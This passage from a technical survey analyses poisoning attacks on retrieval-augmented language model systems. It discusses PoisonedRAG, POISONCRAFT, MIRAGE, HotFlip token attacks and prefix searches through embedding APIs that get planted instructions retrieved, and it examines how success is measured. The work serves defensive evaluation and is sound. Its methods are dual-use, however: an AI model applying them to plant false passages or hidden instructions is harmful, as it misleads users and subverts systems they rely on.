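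By this definition, the bypass rate cannot exceed the defended ASR divided by the undefended ASR if the figures come from the same runs. The InceptionRAG figures for HotpotQA with a defence called AVFilter are consistent with this limit, since 75.3 divided by 90.3 is 83%, the reported bypass rate. On Natural Questions, the limit is 72.3 divided by 88.0, or 82%, but the paper reports a bypass rate of 90.4% in both its introduction and its results. Either the rates come from different runs or one of them is wrong. The defended ASR of 72.3% is safer to use because its denominator includes every question.

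### Refusals

When an attack aims to produce a chosen wrong answer, a refusal counts as a failure under every scoring rule, but it counts as a success when the attack aims to make the system refuse.

A defence that works by refusing to answer can lower the attack success rate (ASR) and still leave users without an answer. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that measures how far apart the passages' retrieval scores are and makes the system abstain if the gap is suspiciously large. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, it caught 59 of the 60 target-positive outputs. The ASR fell from 60% to 1%, but the attacker would still have made the system useless for those 59 questions, because users would have received no answer. With five poisoned passages per question, the scores were no longer far apart, and the detector caught none of the 96 target-positive outputs.

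Refusals also depend on the prompt. The system prompt in the CorruptRAG paper instructs the generator to say it does not know the answer if the passages don't contain one. The InceptionRAG prompt instructs it to give a final answer based on the context and doesn't include that option. A generator with permission to refuse can do so instead of choosing an answer when its passages disagree, so this instruction may explain some of the difference between the two papers' success rates.

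### Sampling error

Most of these experiments use 100 questions. Zou and colleagues drew theirs at random. Zhang and colleagues say they followed the same procedure for CorruptRAG, and describe the questions as closed-ended, meaning that each has a short, definite answer. Zou and colleagues did not exclude questions that the unattacked system got wrong.

A random sample still has sampling error. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it for a proportion. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in $n$ independent trials it is

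$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. With 97 successes in 100, the centre is $0.989/1.038 = 0.953$ and the margin is 0.037, so the interval runs from about 92% to 99%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, would give an upper limit above 100%. Near 50% the uncertainty is greater, and 60 successes in 100 are compatible with anything from 50% to 69%. Dekel and colleagues used 1,000 questions per dataset, which reduces the margin near 50% from roughly ten points to three.

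These intervals assume that the questions are independent. In Dahal and Xiong's data, each group of ten questions shares a poisoned corpus, so a passage written for one question can affect another. If the correlation between outcomes within a group is $\rho$, the effective number of questions is $100/(1 + 9\rho)$. Even a correlation of 0.1, for example, would leave about 53 effective questions and widen the interval for 97% to between 88% and 99%. Dahal and Xiong allow for this when comparing defences by resampling whole groups instead of single questions.

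Repeating an experiment on the same questions does not reduce the sampling error from the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues ran each CorruptRAG experiment ten times, which averages out randomness in the generator but not in the choice of questions if these stay the same. Chen and colleagues average each attack on HotpotQA over 27 combinations of generator and defence, all with the same 100 questions. The resulting 2,700 outcomes carry much less information than 2,700 separate questions would.

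When two systems answer the same questions, their outputs should be compared question by question. The cautious prompt removed the target string from 7 HotpotQA outputs and added it to 19. If the prompt had no effect, each of these 26 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 2.9%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the questions are independent. TrustRAG's split of 20 to 20 gives no evidence of a change in the substring count.

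An interval does not account for uncertainty about how the questions were selected. The 92% to 99% range applies only to the kind of questions and targets that Zou and colleagues used, on the system they built. The rate in RAG Security Bench is far below that range.

### Measuring severity

None of these rules weights wrong answers by the harm they do, so a wrong fact about a television show counts as much as a wrong drug dose. Zhang and colleagues introduce *InceptionRAG* with the need for reliable legal, medical and financial advice, but their examples include the number of episodes in a season of *Chicago Fire* and the most expensive time to visit Punta Cana.

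ASR also excludes harm from attacks that don't produce the attacker's target answer. In one of Dahal and Xiong's examples, the user asks which festival in Jharkhand is associated with cattle worship. The correct answer is Sohrai, the attacker wanted Pongal, and the system answered Govatsa Dwadashi. The attack failed by every rule above, but the user still received a false answer. Dahal and Xiong propose separate labels for endorsement of the target, correctness and abstention, which at least distinguish such outcomes.

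With those labels, a severity measure could attach a cost to each outcome:

$$C = w_T\,p_T + w_W\,p_W + w_R\,p_R$$

where $p_T$, $p_W$ and $p_R$ are the shares of answers that endorse the target, are wrong in some other way, or refuse, and the weights $w$ express how bad each is in a given use. ASR is the special case in which $w_T$ is 1 and the other weights are zero.

The weights can determine whether a defence is worth using. The detector described above prevented 59 false answers per 100 poisoned questions and wrongly refused about 1% of clean ones. If one question in 10,000 is poisoned, the detector prevents about 0.6 false answers and causes about 100 needless refusals for every 10,000 questions. It is then worth using only if a false answer does at least about 170 times as much harm as a needless refusal, which is conceivable when the question is about a drug dose but hardly conceivable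 when it is about an episode count.

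## What the attacker knows about users' questions

PoisonedRAG reports a 97% success rate for an attacker who knows the exact wording of a user's question. Few real attackers would know that much. An attacker might instead know what people usually ask about a company, or have a list of questions from a public forum. Several papers have measured how well poisoning works with this kind of knowledge.

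The table orders the possibilities from most knowledge to least, with the question about OpenAI as the example.

| What the attacker knows | Example | How the attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" | Copy the question into the passage |
| The question, but not its wording | Somebody will ask who runs OpenAI | Copy one version and rely on the others being similar |
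| Some of the words | "CEO" and "OpenAI" | Include those words |
| The topic | People will ask about OpenAI's management | Fit the passage to typical questions on the topic |
| A sample of other questions | A thousand questions on many subjects | Fit passages to the sample and hope that new questions resemble it |
| Nothing | None | Publish a plausible falsehood and wait |

The order is only approximate. A large sample of questions from the same users can help an attacker more than the name of a topic, and one rare place name can identify a question better than four common words.

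### Why exact wording nearly guarantees retrieval

Honest writers rarely state the question they are answering. The sentence "Sam Altman returned to lead the company in November 2023" answers the question about OpenAI but shares only the word "the" with it. A passage that opens with the question has a large advantage in retrieval over such a sentence.

For a retriever that compares words, the advantage is visible in the formula. BM25 gives document $d$ the following score for question $q$:

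$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|d|/\bar{\ell}\,\big)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is how often the word $t$ occurs in $d$, $|d|$ is the length of the document, $\bar{\ell}$ is the average document length in the corpus, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words. If a passage contains the whole question, every word of the question adds to its score, and the score is higher if the passage is short.

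Dense retrievers behave similarly. If the retriever uses a single encoder and cosine similarity, a passage identical to the question scores exactly 1, the maximum. Adding a false statement usually lowers the score only slightly, because the statement is about the same subject. This is how black-box PoisonedRAG could fill nearly every place in the retrieved results on Natural Questions without access to the retriever.

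### Paraphrased questions

Zou and colleagues tested what happens when users phrase the question differently. They had GPT-4 write five paraphrases of each target question, such as "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?", and put these to the system without changing the poisoned passages. The table gives the results before and after paraphrasing. F1 is again the average fraction of the five retrieved passages that are poisoned.

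| Dataset | Black-box ASR | Black-box F1 | White-box ASR | White-box F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% → 87% | 0.96 → 0.83 | 97% → 93% | 1.00 → 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | 99% → 93% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 94% → 86% | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| MS-MARCO | 91% → 79% | 0.89 → 0.70 | 90% → 81% | 0.94 → 0.80 |

The attack lost between 4 and 12 points. On MS-MARCO, the average number of poisoned passages among the five retrieved passages fell from about 4.5 to 3.5 in the black-box setting, still a majority. On HotpotQA, retrieval did not get worse, so the loss of 6 to 8 points must have occurred in generation, where the model sometimes answered the reworded question differently from the same kind of evidence.

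PoisonedRAG therefore depends much more on knowing what users will ask than on knowing their exact wording. A paraphrase normally keeps the names in a question, and retrieval relies heavily on those names. Dense retrievers also give synonyms such as "CEO" and "Chief Executive Officer" similar embeddings.

Paraphrasing is a mild test, however, because every paraphrase asks for the same fact. "Is Sam Altman still in charge of OpenAI?" calls for a yes or no, so "Tim Cook" no longer answers the question. A follow-up such as "And who had the job before him?" contains almost nothing to search for until the system fills in the missing names from the conversation. "Who appoints OpenAI's chief executive?" asks for a related fact that the poisoned passage may not cover. The 87% success rate on paraphrases does not measure how well the attack works on any of these questions.

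### Two or four words of the question

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the number of words the attacker knows. They used two public test collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific documents and 300 queries) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents on health and nutrition and 323 queries). For each query, they added five documents to the corpus and checked whether at least one reached the top ten.

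Each added document contained none, some or all of the query, followed by a standard malicious instruction from a prompt-injection benchmark. To choose which query words to include, Sung and colleagues discarded very short words, very common words and words absent from the corpus, then picked two or four of the rest at random. They tested BM25, latent semantic analysis (LSA, an older method that represents a text as numbers based on which words tend to occur together), and a hybrid that merges the two rankings. The figures below are for the hybrid.

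| Queries | Average usable words | Two words: share of query known | Two words: exposure | Four words: share of query known | Four words: exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, at least eight usable words (162) | 10.6 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| SciFact, all (300) | 8.3 | 27.8% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| NFCorpus, all (323) | 2.5 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

On the long SciFact queries, an attacker who knew a fifth of the usable words got a poisoned document into the top ten for 39.5% of the 162 queries (95% interval about 32% to 47%). Knowing two fifths of the words raised this to about 90%, and knowing the whole query raised it to 100%, even with a single poisoned document. An attacker who knows two fifths of the usable words, or about four words, therefore gets most of the benefit of knowing the exact wording.

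The NFCorpus row mostly measures an attacker with full knowledge, because its queries are so short. Two words cover 57.6% of them completely, and four words cover 90.7%. This helps explain why two words almost always seem to be enough there. The same effect appears within SciFact. Subtracting the long queries from the total leaves 138 shorter ones, for which two words gave about 64% exposure and four words about 99%. The share of the query that the attacker knows is a better guide to exposure than the number of words.

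Several features of the experiment favour the attacker. Both parts of the hybrid retriever depend on which words occur in a document, so each query word the attacker knows can directly raise a poisoned document's score. Sung and colleagues also tested a small modern dense retriever, BGE-small, and found 100% exposure on both collections when the poisoned documents consisted of the query alone, but did not repeat the two-word and four-word tests with it. The collections hold a few thousand documents, and in a corpus of millions many more unpoisoned documents would contain the same two words. The retriever also returns ten documents, and a poisoned document is more likely to appear among ten than among five.

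The experiment tested only retrieval, so no language model answered the queries, and the added documents contained instructions unrelated to the subject instead of false answers. Even when the attacker had the whole query, 54.7% of the SciFact queries still had a relevant genuine document in the top ten alongside the poison. The attacker's actual success rate through those documents could therefore be far lower than the 89.5% exposure, which is an upper limit.

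Partial knowledge can also help the attacker avoid detection. A document that copies the whole question gets the best retrieval but is also the easiest to detect. Sung and colleagues tried a filter that rejects any document containing too large a share of the query's words, with rarer words counting for more. With a threshold of 95%, it removed every document that repeated the full query, but documents with only four of the words still reached the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact queries and 22.3% of NFCorpus queries. Lowering the threshold to 40% cut these figures to 5.3% and 0.3%, but it also made ordinary search much worse, with ranking quality on the clean SciFact corpus falling from 0.465 to 0.082 on a standard scale from 0 to 1.

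Poisoned text aimed at one question can also be retrieved for another. Sung and colleagues put the poisoned documents for all NFCorpus queries into one corpus and tested the LSA retriever on it. The top ten results included poisoned text written for the query itself for 80.5% of queries, and at least one poisoned document of any kind for 96.6%. For about one query in six, therefore, the only poisoned documents in the top ten had been written for other queries. However, almost a third of the corpus was poisoned, which few attackers could manage.

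### POISONCRAFT and its shadow questions

An attacker who does not know the target question may still have other questions. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *POISONCRAFT*, give the attacker a set of "shadow" questions that resemble those of real users, and full access to the retriever's parameters. The attack adjusts part of each poisoned passage to raise its average similarity to a small batch $B$ of shadow questions on one topic:

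$$\max_{C}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B}\mathrm{sim}(s,C)$$

where $C$ is the passage. If the batch is typical, the passage ends up in a part of the embedding space where new questions on the topic are also likely to fall, and it can outrank genuine passages for questions that the attacker has never seen.

POISONCRAFT's aim is easier to achieve than PoisonedRAG's. The attacker wants the system to recommend a particular website, and the answer may stay correct, so the generator doesn't have to reject any genuine evidence.

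Shao and colleagues used a fifth of the Natural Questions and HotpotQA test questions as shadow questions and the rest for evaluation. For comparison, they adapted PoisonedRAG to the same aim and gave it the shadow questions in place of the target questions. The table shows how often at least one poisoned passage reached the top five and how often GPT-4o-mini then recommended the website, both as shares of all test questions.

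| Retriever and dataset | POISONCRAFT retrieved | POISONCRAFT successful | PoisonedRAG retrieved | PoisonedRAG successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Natural Questions | 37.7% | 31.9% | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| SimCSE, Natural Questions | 17.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Contriever, HotpotQA | 97.6% | 96.4% | 82.7% | 58.8% |
| SimCSE, HotpotQA | 70.6% | 68.4% | 47.0% | 22.5% |

The Natural Questions rows show how much PoisonedRAG depends on the attacker knowing the question. When the attacker had the exact wording and the same retriever, poisoned passages took nearly all of the five places. When the attacker had only questions on other subjects, at least one poisoned passage was retrieved for about one question in eighteen. The change weakened the attack much less on HotpotQA, and Shao and colleagues attribute this to HotpotQA's questions being more alike. The value of a sample of questions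 therefore depends on how varied the real questions are, which an attacker would find hard to judge in advance.

Success also varied by subject within Natural Questions. Questions on music, sports and entertainment were the most vulnerable, and those on science, economics and literature the least.

POISONCRAFT's attacker poisons 0.5% of the corpus, or about 13,400 passages on Natural Questions. That is nearly five passages for each of the roughly 2,760 evaluation questions, as in PoisonedRAG. But PoisonedRAG could attack ten questions with 50 passages, while POISONCRAFT's attacker has to place all 13,400 without knowing which will be useful.

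The attack also needs knowledge of the retriever in place of knowledge of the questions. When Shao and colleagues left out the part of the passage that the attack tunes against the retriever, Contriever returned no poisoned passages, even though they still contained the ten most frequent words of the shadow questions. Passages tuned for Contriever reached its top fifty for 69% of questions, but reached the top fifty of four other retrievers for only 3% to 5%.

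Paraphrasing the users' questions made little difference with Contriever, where success on Natural Questions rose from 31.9% to 33.2%. With SimCSE, success fell from 15.2% to 11.8% on Natural Questions and from 68.4% to 54.6% on HotpotQA. An attack made without the exact wording of the questions depends less on that wording, but paraphrasing can still reduce its success.

The shadow questions and the evaluation questions come from the same benchmark, so they share a style, a period and a mix of subjects. Questions taken from a forum or an old search log would probably resemble a system's real questions less closely. A more demanding test would take the shadow questions from one source and the evaluation questions from another.

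### How MIRAGE works

MIRAGE claims to need no sample, no topic and no access to the target system. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker's aim in terms of the questions that users might ask about a fact. If $f$ is the fact, $f'$ its false version and $Q(f)$ the unknown distribution of questions about it, the attacker looks for the single document $d$ that solves

$$\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q(f)}\big[\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{ret}}(q,d)\;\mathbb{1}_{\mathrm{gen}}(q,f',d)\big].$$

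The first indicator equals 1 when the retriever returns $d$, and the second equals 1 when the answer agrees with $f'$. PoisonedRAG in effect replaces $Q(f)$ with one known question, while MIRAGE replaces it with questions that a language model generates.

The attack starts from a genuine public document that states the fact. The language model writes three questions about the fact in the style of each of six imaginary users, including a novice, a critic and an expert. It then rewrites the document to state the false version of the fact and adds one question per imaginary user, phrased to fit the surrounding text.

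In the last stage, the attacker does not use the target system, whose models are unknown, and runs surrogate models instead. A surrogate retriever measures how similar the false document is to a batch of the invented questions. A surrogate generator answers one of those questions from the genuine and false documents together, and a judge decides whether the false document misled the generator. The document's score is the average of the two results. A language model then compares the best and worst drafts so far, explains the difference and writes new drafts, for up to 20 rounds.

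### MIRAGE compared with PoisonedRAG

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets with longer documents than the usual benchmarks: BioASQ (biomedical literature), FinQA (financial reports) and TiEBe (news events). They ran 1,000 trials on each. In every trial, they built a false version of one source document without using the dataset's question about it, added the false version to the clean corpus, and then asked that question. The target system retrieved five documents with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and answered with GPT-4o mini, while the attack used different models as surrogates.

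The task had two versions. In the fact-level version, the attacker falsified one chosen fact and the question was about it. In the document-level version, the attacker falsified many facts in the document, and the question could be about any of them. PoisonedRAG was given the questions MIRAGE had invented instead of the real ones, and could plant only one document.

The published success rates cover only the trials in which the retriever returned the poisoned document. For BioASQ, for example, the reported 78.34% is 593 successes out of 757 retrieved documents. The "overall" columns in the table below show the published rate multiplied by the retrieval rate. This gives the success rate over all 1,000 trials, which can be compared with the ASR elsewhere.

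| Dataset and version | PoisonedRAG retrieved | PoisonedRAG success once retrieved | PoisonedRAG overall | MIRAGE retrieved | MIRAGE success once retrieved | MIRAGE overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ, fact | 69.6% | 56.3% | 39.2% | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| FinQA, fact | 93.1% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| TiEBe, fact | 99.9% | 54.4% | 54.3% | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| BioASQ, document | 32.2% | 26.4% | 8.5% | 40.2% | 46.8% | 18.8% |
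| FinQA, document | 42.9% | 39.2% | 16.8% | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% |
| TiEBe, document | 92.5% | 12.8% | 11.8% | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |

MIRAGE outperforms PoisonedRAG by 12 to 21 points in the fact-level version. Most of the gain on BioASQ and TiEBe comes from the generator, which repeats the false claim in MIRAGE's document more often once that document is retrieved. The gain in retrieval is small because PoisonedRAG already retrieves well with the invented questions. In the document-level version, both attacks succeed in fewer than one in five trials, and on FinQA they differ by only five trials in 1,000.

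Two attacks that normally need typical questions on a topic did worse with the invented questions. Chen and colleagues had to tune one of them, corpus poisoning, against a surrogate retriever. Its document reached the top five in 66% to 98% of fact-level trials, but its overall success rate was 25% to 42%. The other attack, DIGA, got its document into the top five in 1% of trials on BioASQ, 6% on TiEBe and 36% on FinQA, and hardly ever misled the generator.

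An attack counts as successful here if an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, finds the answer both wrong and in agreement with the poisoned document. By a second automatic measure, which uses a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, MIRAGE succeeded in only 10% of the retrieved BioASQ cases, slightly fewer than PoisonedRAG. Chen and colleagues prefer the judge because it agreed with human labels much more closely on TiEBe.

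In other tests on BioASQ, MIRAGE's overall success rate barely changed when the system retrieved 20 documents instead of five. Its document was among those retrieved in 95.1% of trials, but success once retrieved fell to 62.8%, so the overall rate was 59.7%, compared with 59.3% for five documents. POISONCRAFT with Contriever on Natural Questions showed the same pattern, with exposure rising from 37.7% to 56.9% while success stayed at about 31%. Retrieving more documents improves the chance that a poisoned document is retrieved when the attacker is unsure of the question, but it also gives the generator more unpoisoned text to weigh against the false claim.

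Chen and colleagues also report a live demonstration in which GPT-5, with its reasoning mode on, cited false pages from a news site they had set up. They supplied the page's address as a candidate source rather than wait for a search engine to rank it. The demonstration is evidence about how the model handles conflicting sources, but it does not test whether a search would have found the page.

### Whether MIRAGE needs no knowledge of the questions

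Chen and colleagues state that the attacker knows neither the wording nor the topic of users' questions, and they support this by keeping the test questions out of the attack. This does hide the wording from the attacker. But every test question is about the document the attack started from, so the attacker in effect knows the topic.

In the fact-level version, the attacker knows more than that. To invent questions, the attacker gives a language model the source document and "its corresponding correct answer", and asks for questions that would lead to this answer. The answer appears to be that of the test question. Otherwise, success rates of 75% to 96% would be hard to explain, since a document with one falsified fact can mislead only people who ask about that fact. Few natural questions fit a given document and answer, which makes the test question easier to guess.

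Chen and colleagues checked how closely the invented questions matched the real ones. On BioASQ, the cosine similarity between each test question and the questions invented for it averaged 0.82 in the fact-level version, compared with 0.43 for the closest set invented for any other document. This supports their claim that the invented questions are a good substitute for real ones, but it also means that the attacker had something close to a set of paraphrases of the test questions.

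On BioASQ, the choice of source document also helps the attacker. The dataset links each question to several relevant documents, and Chen and colleagues kept the one whose embedding was closest to the question. A false document that closely follows a highly ranked original tends to rank highly too. When they started from a paraphrase of the source document, retrieval fell by only three points, to 72.6%, and overall success fell from 59.3% to about 52%. The attacker therefore has less need for the exact text of the source, but the paraphrase still contains the fact that the test question is about.

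PoisonedRAG's results in the two papers show how much it helps the attacker to know which fact users will ask about. In both papers, the attacker lacks the real question and uses substitutes. When the substitutes were about unrelated subjects, at least one poisoned passage reached the top five for between 1% and 6% of questions on Natural Questions. In MIRAGE's test, where the substitutes were about the right fact, the figure was between 70% and 100%. The retrievers and collections also differ, and MIRAGE's collections are much smaller, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

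On the scale at the start of this section, the fact-level version of MIRAGE belongs near the top, next to an attacker who knows the question but not its wording. The document-level version belongs lower, near an attacker who knows only the topic. Its overall success rate of 16% to 19% is the better estimate for an attacker who knows which document people will consult but not what they will want from it. The rate is lower than in the fact-level version partly because the attacker knows less, and partly because a single document has to be convincing about many false facts at once.

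How much this weakens the claim depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants to spread one particular falsehood, for example about a drug or a company, already knows which fact to target. The fact-level results are relevant to that attacker, and MIRAGE shows that one document can work even if the attacker doesn't know the exact wording of the question. As with a natural trigger, it is still uncertain how often users will ask about the chosen fact, because MIRAGE's fact-level tests contain only questions about it. An attacker who wants to mislead users whatever they ask about would need a false document for each fact, or a method such as POISONCRAFT's, which reached 32% on varied questions using thousands of passages and the retriever's parameters.

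## What the attacker knows about the retriever

POISONCRAFT's attacker has the retriever's parameters but doesn't know the users' questions, while PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker knows the question but has no access to the retriever. Most papers classify attackers as white-box or black-box by their access to the retriever, but attackers called "black-box" differ widely in what they can find out.

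### Six kinds of access

| Access | What the attacker can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Which changes of wording would raise a passage's score | The scores of competing passages |
| Embedding interface | The score of any passage against any question, by trial and error | The scores of competing passages |
| Ranked results | Whether a planted passage outranks the others | How to improve one that doesn't |
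| Final answers | Whether the whole attack worked | Whether a failure occurred in retrieval or in generation |
| A surrogate retriever | Scores under a different model | Whether the real retriever would agree |
| Nothing | Only that passages similar to the question tend to rank highly | Everything else |

The rows are only roughly in order of power. An attacker with the parameters can calculate a passage's exact score but can't tell whether it will reach the top-k, because that depends on what else is in the corpus. An attacker who can only search the system and read the results can see immediately whether the passage is in the top-k.

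Knowing which model a system uses gives an attacker much of this access. Anyone can download Contriever, so an attacker who learns that a system uses it can also get its parameters. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its embedding models secret, but sells embeddings of any text a customer sends. The practical obstacle for an attacker may therefore be finding out which model the system uses.

### Three attackers called black-box

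PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker can't query the retriever. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) also describes its attacker as black-box, but this attacker can obtain the embedding of any text from the same model that the target system uses. The attacker in *RIPRAG* (Xi, Lv and colleagues, 2026) can add documents to the corpus, ask the system questions and read its answers, but can't see any embeddings or scores.

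These definitions conflict. Xi and colleagues class attacks that use the retriever's scores as white-box. Chang and colleagues call their attack black-box, but their attacker computes such scores by comparing embeddings, which makes the attack white-box by Xi and colleagues' definition. Xi and colleagues also regard attacks on an open-source surrogate as an extension of white-box methods, although attacks such as MIRAGE use surrogates because the attacker has no access to the target.

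All three attackers know the target question, so none of these papers tests an attacker who lacks both the question and access to the retriever.

### How gradient-based attacks raise similarity

The best-known attack with full access to a retriever predates PoisonedRAG. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to create a few passages that a dense retriever would return for a wide range of questions. Their attacker, like the one in the later POISONCRAFT, has a set of training questions and tries to raise a passage's average similarity to them.

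The attack starts from an ordinary passage and replaces one token at a time. Inside the retriever, each token has its own vector, and the passage's embedding depends smoothly on these vectors. The attacker can therefore compute a gradient, which shows the direction in which a small change to one token's vector would raise the similarity fastest. If $e_t$ is the vector of the current token and $e_{t'}$ that of a possible replacement, the change in similarity is approximately

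$$\Delta \approx (e_{t'} - e_t)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_t}\,\mathrm{sim}(q,a)$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ the passage. This estimate ranks every token in the vocabulary at little cost, and the attacker then needs to test only the most promising ones. The method, HotFlip, comes from earlier work on fooling text classifiers. After thousands of replacements the passage is gibberish to a human reader, but the retriever places it close to the questions. To cover varied questions, Zhong and colleagues sorted the training questions into groups of similar ones and made one passage for each group.

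They measured how often a poisoned passage reached the top 20 results for new questions from the same dataset. With Contriever, a single passage among the 2.7 million in Natural Questions did so for 84% of the questions. Other retrievers were much less vulnerable, though 500 passages were enough to reach the top 20 for at least half of the questions with every retriever tested on Natural Questions. The same passages also worked on other collections. Fifty passages made with Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94% of questions about finance, provided the retriever was still Contriever.

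The experiment did not include a generator, and most of its passages made no false claim. When Zhong and colleagues required each passage to open with a sentence about chemtrails, exposure on Natural Questions fell from 84% to 12% with one passage and from 98% to 60% with ten. The attack also failed on BM25. Passages tuned for Contriever never reached BM25's top 20, and tuning passages for BM25 itself produced a single word, such as "what", repeated 50 times, which had no effect either.

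### The 2025 reproduction

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the original code. The table gives top-20 exposure on Natural Questions. Contriever-ms is Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, and ANCE is another dense retriever.

| Retriever | One passage, original | One passage, reproduced | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, reproduced |
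|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 48.4% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |

The main results held except for Contriever-ms, where the reproduction found the attack far more effective than the original paper had reported. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the 0.5% figure and asked about it, but had received no reply. A single typing error would not explain the whole difference, because their figures for Contriever-ms are higher than the original ones in all six conditions they compared, including 95% against 35% for 50 passages on MS MARCO.

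They also sped up the attack by using the average of the embeddings of a group of questions instead of computing a gradient for every question. This cut the time for one passage from about four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who had no training questions. This attacker sorted the corpus into groups of documents and designed each planted passage to have an embedding close to the average for one group. The test used two small collections, ArguAna, with 8,674 documents, and FiQA, a financial collection with 57,638. Planted passages made up 0.01% of each corpus, or about one passage in ArguAna and six in FiQA. They reached the top 20 for over 80% of questions with Contriever and Contriever-ms, but the attack hardly affected DPR or Dragon+, a stronger dense retriever. The attacker does need the contents of the corpus, and Li and colleagues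 used all of it to form the groups.

Contriever's weakness seems to come largely from how it scores passages. It uses the dot product, which for a question $q$ and a passage $p$ is

$$E(q)^{\top}E(p) = \lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(p)\rVert\cos\theta.$$

A passage can therefore score highly because its embedding is long (large $\lVert E(p)\rVert$), even if the embedding does not point in quite the right direction. On ArguAna, the embeddings of planted passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. An embedding five times the usual length gives a passage an advantage on every question to which it is even moderately similar. With Dragon+, the planted passages' embeddings were only 8% longer than ordinary ones. Cosine similarity divides by the length and removes this advantage, so a system that uses Contriever with cosine similarity should resist the attack better,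 although Li and colleagues did not test this.

Many poisoning papers, including PoisonedRAG and RAG Security Bench, use Contriever as their default retriever. Results for an attacker who has Contriever's parameters but not the questions may therefore be much higher than they would be on systems with other retrievers.

### Retrievers built on large language models

Newer retrievers are often adapted from large language models, and these resist the attack better. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated the white-box attack on six of them, and on Contriever and BGE-M3 for comparison. The table shows top-20 exposure on new questions with 50 planted passages.

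| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attack's success varies widely among the newer retrievers. Linq and Qwen3 are both general-purpose models, but on HotpotQA the attack reached four times as many questions with Linq as with Qwen3. GTE's zeros mean that this search found no effective passage, though one may still exist.

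The task in these tests was also difficult, because 50 passages had to serve thousands of questions that the attacker had not seen. The results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows the question, and who may find the same retriever easy to poison. Chang and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen3's embedding model with one passage per known question and reached the top five for all the FiQA questions they tested. The collections and methods differ, but those differences alone can't explain the gap between at most 11% and 100%.

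### An attack through an embedding interface

Chang and colleagues study planted instructions, such as an order to answer "Yes" to everything or to run a program. These instructions are usually unrelated to the user's question, so a retriever is unlikely to return them. When Chang and colleagues planted such instructions as they were, none reached the top five results for any question on 11 standard search collections. Most earlier tests of planted instructions had skipped retrieval by placing the text directly in the model's prompt.

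This obstacle is smaller for false statements, because even unoptimised disinformation is about the same subject as the question. Chang and colleagues' conclusion that unoptimised text is never retrieved applies to off-topic instructions, not to poisoning in general.

To get the instruction retrieved, the attacker puts a prefix of about ten tokens in front of it. The attacker can find this prefix without gradients by trying many random prefixes, using the embedding interface to measure how similar each prefixed instruction is to the target question, and favouring the tokens that occur in the best prefixes when choosing the next batch. The search uses up to 150,000 embeddings per question, which cost $0.21 with models from OpenAI or Voyage AI and $0.76 with one from Alibaba Cloud.

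All these requests go to the company that sells the embeddings. The operator of the target system sees only one new document, so it could not detect the preparation from its own logs.

Chang and colleagues chose 100 questions from each collection and planted one document for each question. On seven of the 11 collections, prefixes of five to ten tokens got the document into the top five results for nearly every question. On MS MARCO and ArguAna, even prefixes of about 15 tokens typically did so for only a little over 80% of questions, and sometimes 90%. The abstract's claim of "near-100% retrieval across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models" is somewhat too strong for these two collections. They compared the eight models only on FiQA, where the attack reached 100% with seven models and 90% with OpenAI's, but the abstract's wording could suggest that they tested every model on every collection.

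The quality of the competing documents predicted whether the attack succeeded, but the size of the corpus did not. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 to the question when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed.

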